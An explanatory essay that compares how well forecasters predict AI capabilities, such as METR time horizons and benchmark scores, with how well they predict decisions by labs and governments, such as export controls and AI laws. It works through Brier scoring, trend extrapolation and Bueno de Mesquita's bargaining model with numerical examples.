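# Forecasting what AI labs and governments will do, compared with forecasting what AI models will achieve

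## Two kinds of AI forecast and how each is scored

AI forecasters put dates, numbers and probabilities on future developments, which lets others check the forecasts later. Some forecasts are about the technology, such as what score a model will reach on a test or how long a task it will finish unaided. Others are about companies and governments, such as whether a lab will release a model or whether a government will restrict chip sales. Planners use both kinds, often in one document, but the two may not deserve the same trust.

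### Three questions about 2025

A technical milestone question is about what a model will score, solve or be able to do by a given date. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a survey that closed in January 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked 421 respondents to predict the best score on Cybench by 31 December. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and about 25 hours per task. The organisers tied the grading to the 40 tasks in the benchmark's original August 2024 paper, so later changes to the benchmark could not affect the result. The median forecast was 62%. The best model reached 82%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review that Epoch AI wrote with the survey's organisers.

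A conduct question is about what a company, government or other actor will decide or do by a given date. One example is *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public crowd-forecasting platform. The answer would be "Yes" if new controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing or model weights (a model's trained parameters) took effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. The controls had to go beyond the rules of January 2025 and apply broadly, not to a single country or company. A Commerce Department announcement or a rule in the Federal Register would count as proof. The crowd's final forecast was 5%, and no qualifying control took effect.

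A hybrid question depends on both a capability and a decision. Binksmith and colleagues also asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model with a "High" risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, measured before any safeguards. OpenAI's framework at the time set that level at a model that could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. A "Yes" therefore required both a model with that ability and a decision by OpenAI to report it. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance. Nine forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave the same question 40% (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, 2024). OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and in May the organisers announced that they would not be able to settle the question. They later settled it as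 a "Yes", and Epoch AI's review points to GPT-5.2 as the model that seems to have met the threshold.

The difference matters because a capability can exist long before it is widely used. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it has measurable effects on society. Decisions account for much of the delay between these stages. A hospital network preparing for AI-assisted hacking needs to know when models will be able to find flaws in its software, whether the developer will release such a model, and whether a government will intervene. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to capability, since a dangerous capability can do harm before it spreads, while labour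 and education policy can wait until economic effects appear.

A planner should divide her effort according to which part of the forecast is weaker. If lab and government decisions are harder to foresee than model capabilities, she can work from one capability curve and prepare for several policies. If capabilities are harder to foresee, she should work from one expected policy and prepare for several capability curves.

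One view is that AI capabilities are easier to forecast than what labs and governments will do, because capabilities follow measured trends while decisions depend on a few people and on events. A second view is that labs and governments are easier to forecast, because they have stable incentives and mostly keep doing what they were doing, while new capabilities arrive at unexpected times. A third view is that nobody can forecast one without the other, because new capabilities prompt decisions, and decisions about money, chips and releases determine which capabilities appear.

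### Who makes the forecasts

Expert panels are the most direct source of forecasts. Their members know the technology, but Sarma and colleagues point out that they have no track record on the largest question, the arrival of human-level AI. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. That background might seem to suit them better to forecasting what labs and governments will do than what models will achieve. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion.

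Superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for a narrower milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a spring 2026 survey about AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. The median forecast for when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

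Prediction markets let people trade on outcomes, and the price serves as a probability estimate. Platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts without trading. Sarma and colleagues say they react quickly to news and are accurate on short-term, well-specified questions. They are weaker on questions that take decades to settle, partly because traders must tie up their money for that long.

Scenario writers take another approach, writing a connected story in which each development leads to the next. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project, whose researcher Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its members have also had their forecasts graded. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three who entered the 2025 survey under their own names and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The milestones in their own models can be harder to grade. AI Futures Project's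 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moves one author's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, and defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Despite its name, this milestone is a hypothetical choice by a company rather than a capability, and outsiders may never see that choice.

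AI systems have joined these groups as forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the spring survey, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its rolling test of forecasting skill.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable cases. If a legislature has passed one in twenty bills of some type, the base rate for the next such bill is 5%, and a forecaster needs a reason to give a different probability.

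Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many questions. With 84 forecasts at 70%, chance alone typically shifts the observed frequency by five percentage points, so even that many are barely enough to distinguish a forecaster who was right to say 70% from one who should have said 60%. Few collections of AI questions are close to that size.

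Forecast accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a yes-or-no question as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The RAND crowd's 5% on export controls scored (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025, which is excellent. The 30% on OpenAI's risk report scored (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

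An average of such scores depends heavily on which questions went into it. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability p of every event and states it. Her expected score on each question is p(1 − p), and she cannot do better without knowing more about the particular case. Take a set of questions on which events happen 5% of the time. Someone who always says 5% scores:

0.05 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.95 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0475

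On a set of questions where events happen half the time, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. One person's score is less than a fifth of the other's, although neither has shown insight into any individual question.

A skill score corrects for this by measuring improvement over a simple reference forecast, here the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

Zero means no better than the reference, 1 means perfect, and a negative figure means worse than the reference. Suppose a forecaster averages 0.10 on both sets:

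| | Events happen 5% of the time | Events happen 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Skill score | −1.11 | 0.60 |

On the rare events, a person can get a Brier score of 0.10 by answering 28% to every question, which overestimates the chances and scores much worse than repeating the base rate. On the even set, the same score takes something like 68% on every event that happens and 32% on every event that does not, which requires telling the cases apart. Many conduct questions are about rare events. In June and again in December 2025, the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page put the chance of a federal law regulating AI before 2026 at 1%. On a set of questions like that, people who say "no" to everything will get excellent Brier scores.

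ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the index runs from 50% for coin-flip answers to 100% for perfect foresight and leaves every ranking unchanged. The new scale does not help, because a forecaster who always said 5% on the rare-event set would score about 78%.

"Easier to forecast" can mean that the average error is small or that a simple baseline is easy to beat. Anyone who knows the base rate of a rare event can achieve a small average error, but beating the base rate requires identifying the one case in twenty that goes the other way, which is usually the case a planner cares about most. Similarly, a benchmark is predictable if extending last year's scores in a straight line gives nearly the right answer, but a forecaster who only matches that line has a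 skill score of zero.

### Why the two kinds are hard to compare

Milestone forecasts are often numbers or dates, but the simple Brier score applies only to yes-or-no questions. An error of 20 percentage points on Cybench therefore can't be compared directly with a 5% forecast on export controls. One can turn a numerical forecast into a yes-or-no forecast about whether the result will exceed some threshold, but the Brier score then depends on the threshold chosen. A forecaster whose median is 62% gives even odds to a result above 62%, so her Brier score at that threshold is 0.25 whatever happens. If she also gives a 95% chance to a result above 40%, and the result is above 40%, her Brier score at that threshold is 0.0025. Statisticians can score the whole distribution by averaging over all possible thresholds, but forecasters must have stated a full distribution, and published summaries often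 include only the median.

The date of the forecast matters as much as its form. The RAND crowd's 5% was its last figure before the export-control question closed. A participant's *Forecasted Questions* page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative shows the crowd at 55% on 9 May and 10% three weeks before the deadline. A forecast of 55% would have scored 0.30, compared with 0.0025 for the closing forecast. Respondents to the 2025 survey had to submit their forecasts more than eleven months ahead, so comparing their errors with those of a platform's closing forecasts would unfairly favour the platform.

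The base rate of a question set depends partly on its writers, who tend to ask about what seems uncertain or important to them. In September 2025, one Metaculus page showed two conduct questions about American restrictions on AI. The page gave a 0.6% chance that before 2026 the United States would cap the computing capacity that people or companies may own, and a 65% chance that it would impose export controls on some generative AI software by then. If both figures were exactly right, the expected Brier scores would be 0.006 and 0.23, so the second question would look nearly forty times as hard as the first.

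The wording of a question can reverse a forecast's grade. A later question on the RAND platform, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), covered controls on frontier AI models up to 31 July 2026 and again excluded any measure limited to a single entity. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the Trump administration issued an export-control directive against two new Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted it less than three weeks later. Because the directive applied to only one company, it could not resolve the question as "Yes", even though anyone who had predicted that Washington would use export controls on a frontier model that summer was right. On the prediction market Kalshi, a contract on Nvidia's H200 chips reaching mainland China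 before 2027 pays out only on physical delivery, so a trader can predict the export licence correctly and still lose because no shipment arrives. Loose wording can also help a forecaster. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would lead "a major leaderboard" and counted the prediction as correct after one topped the ranking for a single task.

Milestone questions have similar scoring problems. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count a reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because OpenAI's model had taken the best of five attempts. Epoch AI changed the final result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. But corrections like these move a numerical grade by only a few points. Reversing the ruling on a yes-or-no question can change the score far more. On the export controls question, it would raise the crowd's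 Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.0025 to 0.9025.

Even comparisons between forecasters, which have received far more attention than comparisons between kinds of question, depend on the mix of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, projects from current trends that AI systems will catch up with the best humans around November 2026 on ForecastBench and around June 2027 on Metaculus's own test. It attributes part of the gap between the two dates to differences in the questions. ForecastBench draws half its yes-or-no questions from statistical series, while Metaculus staff write theirs by hand and include numerical ones. More generally, *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they choose to forecast.

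The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* sets out a difficulty-adjusted Brier score for ranking people who answered different questions. It reduces the penalty for a poor forecast on a hard question and the reward for a good forecast on an easy one. For questions taken from markets, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code. Because the score removes differences in difficulty, it cannot show whether the conduct of labs and governments is easier to forecast than the capabilities of models.

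## The case that technical progress is easier to forecast

Forecasters who find technical progress easier to predict mostly extrapolate trends by fitting a line to past measurements and continuing it. They expect this to work because several companies and thousands of researchers pursue different ideas at once, so one team's failure matters little if another team succeeds. A release policy or an export rule, by contrast, can depend on what one person decides in one week.

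The statistical argument is that independent errors partly cancel. If a year's progress consisted of 25 independent advances, each with the same average size and a standard deviation of half that average, the total would have a standard deviation of only 10% of its average (50% ÷ √25), compared with 50% for a single advance. But AI labs are not fully independent, because they compete for the same chips and copy each other's methods. A shortage or breakthrough can affect all of them at once, and then the errors don't cancel.

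Competition also limits how far any one company can move the frontier, which is the best result any model has reached. The runner-up's best model sets the frontier if the leading lab holds back its own. If the measure doubles every six months and the runner-up is two months behind, the frontier would be about 21% lower (1 − 2^(−2/6)) until the leader released its model.

### What drives the trends

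Labs spend money on chips and researchers. More chips let a lab train larger models and run more experiments, and better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Better models then attract revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and researchers. Forecasters who extrapolate these trends expect capabilities to keep growing for as long as the inputs do.

The writer Benjamin Todd divides technical progress into four drivers: pretraining on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting a model compute for longer on each answer, and software that lets a model use tools and work as an agent. In March 2025 he argued that all four would keep working through 2028. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that so far they had. Todd had also extrapolated the trend to estimate capabilities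 at the end of 2026, and those estimates were too low.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to predict the timing of AI progress from growth in its inputs. He estimated that the computing power used for leading models grew about 3.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms had an equivalent effect. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year and by about 10,000 over four years. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents.

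Aschenbrenner then compared this with the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He argued that a second jump of that size would make human-level AI plausible by 2027. The calculation starts from measurable quantities, but it also assumes that equal growth in inputs produces equal growth in ability, and a comparison with schoolchildren cannot test that assumption.

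### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures ability directly, so forecasters can extrapolate it without converting inputs into abilities. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

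METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human T minutes:

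log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(T)

More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂(T) = α ÷ β, and the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

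When METR plotted these horizons against release dates for models from 2019 to early 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny changes in the data would give very different ceilings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than the method.

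Progress has also stayed smooth when there were reasons to think it might jump. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because labs were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training much larger models. The labs did both, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found progress only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

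### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Exponential growth has a simple formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. An error in H₀ changes the forecast by the same proportion at every date, while the effect of an error in d grows with t.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, used this method on 14 January 2026 to predict the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. As Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains, the record holder at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. With a doubling time of exactly six months, the formula gives:

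5 × 2^(12/6) = 20 hours

The true long-run rate was slightly slower, so the trend implied just under 20 hours. Recent growth seemed faster, though she was not sure, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She thought there was a 20% chance that the result would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. By the formula, her median corresponds to a doubling time of 5.3 months, 15 hours to 7.6 months, and 40 hours to 4 months.

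A doubling time of 3.6 months gives a very different answer:

5 × 2^(12/3.6) = 50 hours

This is two and a half times the result with a six-month doubling time, and it is above her 80th percentile. Over two years, the formula gives 80 hours with the six-month doubling time and about 508 hours with the shorter one.

Cotra's forecast looked too low within weeks. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by early March its estimate for the model was about 12 hours. The six-month trend would have put the frontier at 6.7 hours by then. In March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months requires a doubling time of about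 3.3 months.

The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence on its own, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6.7 hours that the old trend predicted. Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. METR had 19 tasks that it estimated would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She also pointed out that AI agents had completed very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

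### The choice of fitting window

Forecasts that extrapolate time horizons depend largely on which past measurements are used. METR's first estimate of the doubling time was seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that METR's early suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. After METR enlarged its set of tasks, the trend since 2024 was about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Greenblatt's figures from August 2025 differ again. The table applies each doubling time to a five-hour starting point.

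| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (Greenblatt) | 210 days | 17 hours |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 20 hours |
| January to August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 33 hours |
| Since 2024, on METR's enlarged task set | 3.6 months | 50 hours |

The highest estimate is three times the lowest, even though all of them come from measuring the same kind of task. Defenders of the method can reply that the estimates differ less when expressed as dates. On a six-month trend the horizon reaches 50 hours after 20 months instead of 12, so a planner who picked the slower trend would be eight months late if the faster one held.

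Choosing a window also requires a view about causes. The LessWrong post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. Labs could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it took up a small part of their computing budgets, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If that is right, the most recent trend is a poor guide to the next two years, and a forecaster would need to know how labs divide these budgets to anticipate the slowdown.

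### Too few long tasks

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR has few long tasks and often has to estimate how long they would take a person. Experts estimated the human time for 29% of METR's 228 tasks because METR had no usable human attempts or too few successful ones. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom. If the trend doubles every six months, that gap equals 22 months of progress, so this measurement alone could not show whether the frontier was ahead of the trend or behind it.

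The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

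ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons of the best models are too low compared with those of older models. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the published one.

Cotra's forecast is also hard to check against METR's published results. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Her median was 24 hours, so those tasks could not have settled the question. METR also warns against treating its published results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the capacity to test every release. It names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a result. A forecast of the longest published horizon is therefore partly a forecast of which models METR will measure.

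### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

A straight line on METR's chart suggests that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take them 30 is as large an advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes in its formula that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it.

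Difficulty for AI models was nearly flat across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. A 4-minute task was about as hard as a 15-minute one, for example, so the first of the two tenfold increases was much easier than the second. The new curves beat METR's approach on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used to test predictions of success on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

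This matters less for the trend than it might seem, because Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the most capable models. They also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR may in effect have been plotting ability, which would make the smoothness of its trend more meaningful.

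Beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks, nobody knows how human time relates to difficulty. If the curve has another flat stretch between a day and a week, where longer tasks are barely harder, horizons could leap from one to the other with little real improvement. If the curve is steep there, horizons could stall while models keep getting better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" partly reflect the choice of measure. A forecaster can still predict whether the number on METR's chart will pass 24 hours, since that doesn't depend on equal steps, but it is harder to use the number to decide how worried to be.

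Cotra doubts that very long horizons will keep a clear meaning. A team can divide a month-long software project into pieces, whereas one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish. If most long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. Even so, it could work for many software projects, and a planner could then infer very little from the measured horizon about how large a project AI agents could finish.

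### Benchmarks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that benchmark numbers are rising quickly but denies that performance on real work is keeping pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. METR had no reliable measurements of the newest models, so the extrapolations convert the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the frontier as a whole on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

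Some of this gap is unsurprising. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR warns that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An 80% threshold is also sensitive to impossible tasks, a criticism Naam addresses in his post. If 15% of a company's requests were impossible, a perfect model would succeed 85% of the time, and a very good one could fall below 80% even on short tasks.

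A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would do little harm to trend extrapolation. If real work always lagged the benchmark by a factor of 40, a planner could correct for it by adding a fixed delay, which would be about 21 months with a four-month doubling time. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, the two have different doubling times, and no fixed correction would work. Four months of data from one company can't establish this, though it is the right kind of evidence. An Epoch AI test also supports the existence of a gap, though not its growth. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an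 employee.

The type of work may explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

METR tested that possibility in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added to its measurements of public models and concluded that these capabilities were both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The new tests included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT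 Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at four months, which fits recent models better than METR's first estimate of seven. At that rate, a five-hour time horizon would grow to 40 hours in a year, which matches Cotra's 80th percentile.

The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and critic of fast AI timelines, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Forecasters cannot extrapolate from the evaluation-design result because a score of zero gives them no trend to extend. Models may start to produce useful evaluations in three months or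 in three years, and the trend in programming tasks does not show which.

### Evidence that would count against the view

Cotra and Todd both started from the measured trend and forecast too little progress. A forecaster can respond by shortening the doubling time, as Cotra did in March. But if forecasts with the shorter doubling time are also too low, the growth is not a simple exponential and the formula is wrong. The fair test is to fit the trend to data up to a given date, forecast the following year, and measure the error in doublings.

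AI's contribution to AI research could produce that pattern. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's 5 November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If time horizons had been doubling every four months and their growth sped up in the same proportion, they would grow 15-fold in a year at the low end of that interval and 512-fold at the high end. A forecaster who accepts that interval has very little idea where the frontier will be in twelve months, even if the past trend looks smooth.

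The view would also be weaker if single decisions began to move the frontier. METR's chart covers public models, so it would flatten if the leading labs all stopped releasing their best systems, even if those systems kept improving. If a delay by one lab held back the frontier for six months or more, that would show that its competitors were not close enough to make up for it.

Finally, forecasts of what labs and governments do could turn out to be more accurate. Trend extrapolation is not hard to beat, because its errors are large even when it works. Cotra's middle range for 2026, for example, ran from 15 to 40 hours. Suppose forecasters can predict a year ahead which laws will pass and which models companies will release, and are right nine times in ten on questions where repeating the base rate would do much worse. Then the averaging of many teams' efforts has not made technical progress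 easier to forecast than the decisions of labs and governments.

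## The case that the conduct of labs and governments is easier to forecast

One argument that conduct is easier to forecast is that the aims of labs and other organisations are lasting and visible, so outsiders can often work out what they will do. A chipmaker that wants to sell chips this year will want to sell them next year, and an AI lab that needs revenue and a lead over its rivals will go on needing both. Another argument is that most proposed laws, treaties and pauses never happen, so even a forecaster who knows nothing about the people involved will usually be right to predict no change.

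Nobody seems to have combined the case for forecasting from incentives with the case for simple rules, such as "no change", into a single argument about AI. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has long defended forecasting from incentives, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock produced the best-known evidence for simple rules. Tetlock doubts that Bueno de Mesquita's models do better than such rules.

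### Forecasting no change

Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which he co-wrote. The project ran for almost 20 years. Each question had three possible answers, and the experts rated how likely each one was. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of questions about whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election.

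The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock asked hard questions and that the fixed answer choices kept the random guesser from making absurd mistakes. Collins replies in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts should be compared with the simple rules, which had the same answer choices and still did better. He concludes that people who know the base rates should just predict the most common outcome.

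For an AI law, a forecaster can take the base rate for similar proposals and adjust it for the time the question covers. If the chance of success is h per year and stays constant, the chance within t years is:

1 − (1 − h)^t

If the chance of a change is 5% a year, the chance of at least one change is 23% over five years and 40% over ten. "No change" is therefore a good forecast for next year but a much weaker one for the next decade.

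Forecasts of "no change" also become less accurate over time for political regimes. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) took the 1980 scores of about 100 countries on a scale from 0 (autocracy) to 100 (democracy) and predicted that they would never change. During the 1980s, this forecast had a median error of zero and a mean error of 8 points, half that of his own model. By 2001–2008, its mean error had grown to 29 points, compared with 19 for the model. About three-quarters of the countries' scores had changed by 2008, but a chance of change below 5% a year is enough to produce that result. Most questions about AI policy close within a year or two, when a forecast of "no change" is most accurate.

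A forecaster who predicts "no change" for a lab must decide what that means. If the lab has released a major model every four months, "no change" means that it keeps releasing them at that rate. For the lab's written safety policy, "no change" means that the text stays the same.

Choosing what to count is harder. Legislators introduce some bills only to make a point, so the success rate of all AI bills is a poor guide to the chances of one that party leaders support. The counted cases may also be unrepresentative. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of military alliances. Attackers avoid countries whose allies they expect to fight, so the most reliable alliances never enter the data. Alliances then look unreliable, because allies often fail to help the countries that are attacked. A count of export controls would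 similarly leave out every threat that made a company change its plans before the government acted.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that forecasters can use incentives to identify the rare cases in which predicting "no change" is wrong. He says the Soviet economy declined for years without endangering the leadership, until a small further decline left too little money to sustain the system and led to a seemingly sudden collapse.

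### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bueno de Mesquita asks experts to describe the actors in a dispute instead of predicting how it will end. They put each actor's preferred outcome on a numerical scale, then rate its influence and its interest in the issue, meaning how much priority it gives to this dispute over others. The first estimate is an average weighted by influence and interest:

forecast = Σ(influence × interest × position) ÷ Σ(influence × interest)

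Suppose a government is deciding how tightly to restrict sales of AI chips to a rival country, where 0 means no limits and 100 means a total ban.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Interest | Weight (influence × interest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 40 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Security agencies | 100 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Chipmaker | 0 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 |
| AI lab | 70 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

The first estimate is:

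(80 × 40 + 40 × 100 + 60 × 0 + 20 × 70) ÷ 200 = 43

The second stage simulates bargaining. Bueno de Mesquita has not published his code, which his former firm owns, but *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reconstructs an older version from his papers. In each round, every actor considers pressing every other actor to adopt its position. The chance of winning, P, is the share of support for the challenger's position. Every actor supports whichever of the two positions is closer to its own, and its support counts for more if it has a larger weight or a stronger preference between them.

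The target may also give in without a fight, which is likelier if it has little interest in the issue. If actors are neutral about risk, and a target left alone would stay where it is, the expected gain from a challenge simplifies to:

gain = 2d × [1 − 2s(1 − P)]

Here d is the distance between the two positions as a fraction of the scale, and s is the target's interest. Take the president and the chipmaker, who are 40 points apart, so d = 0.4. Everyone except the chipmaker is closer to 40 than to 0, which gives the president a 140 ÷ 200 = 0.7 chance of winning. The expected gains are:

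President: 0.8 × [1 − 2 × 1.0 × 0.3] = 0.32

Chipmaker: 0.8 × [1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.7] = −0.096

The president expects to gain from a fight and the chipmaker expects to lose, so the chipmaker offers a compromise. It moves by the distance between them multiplied by the ratio of the two figures, which is 40 × 0.096 ÷ 0.32 = 12 points. They would have fought if both had expected to gain, and neither would have moved if both had expected to lose.

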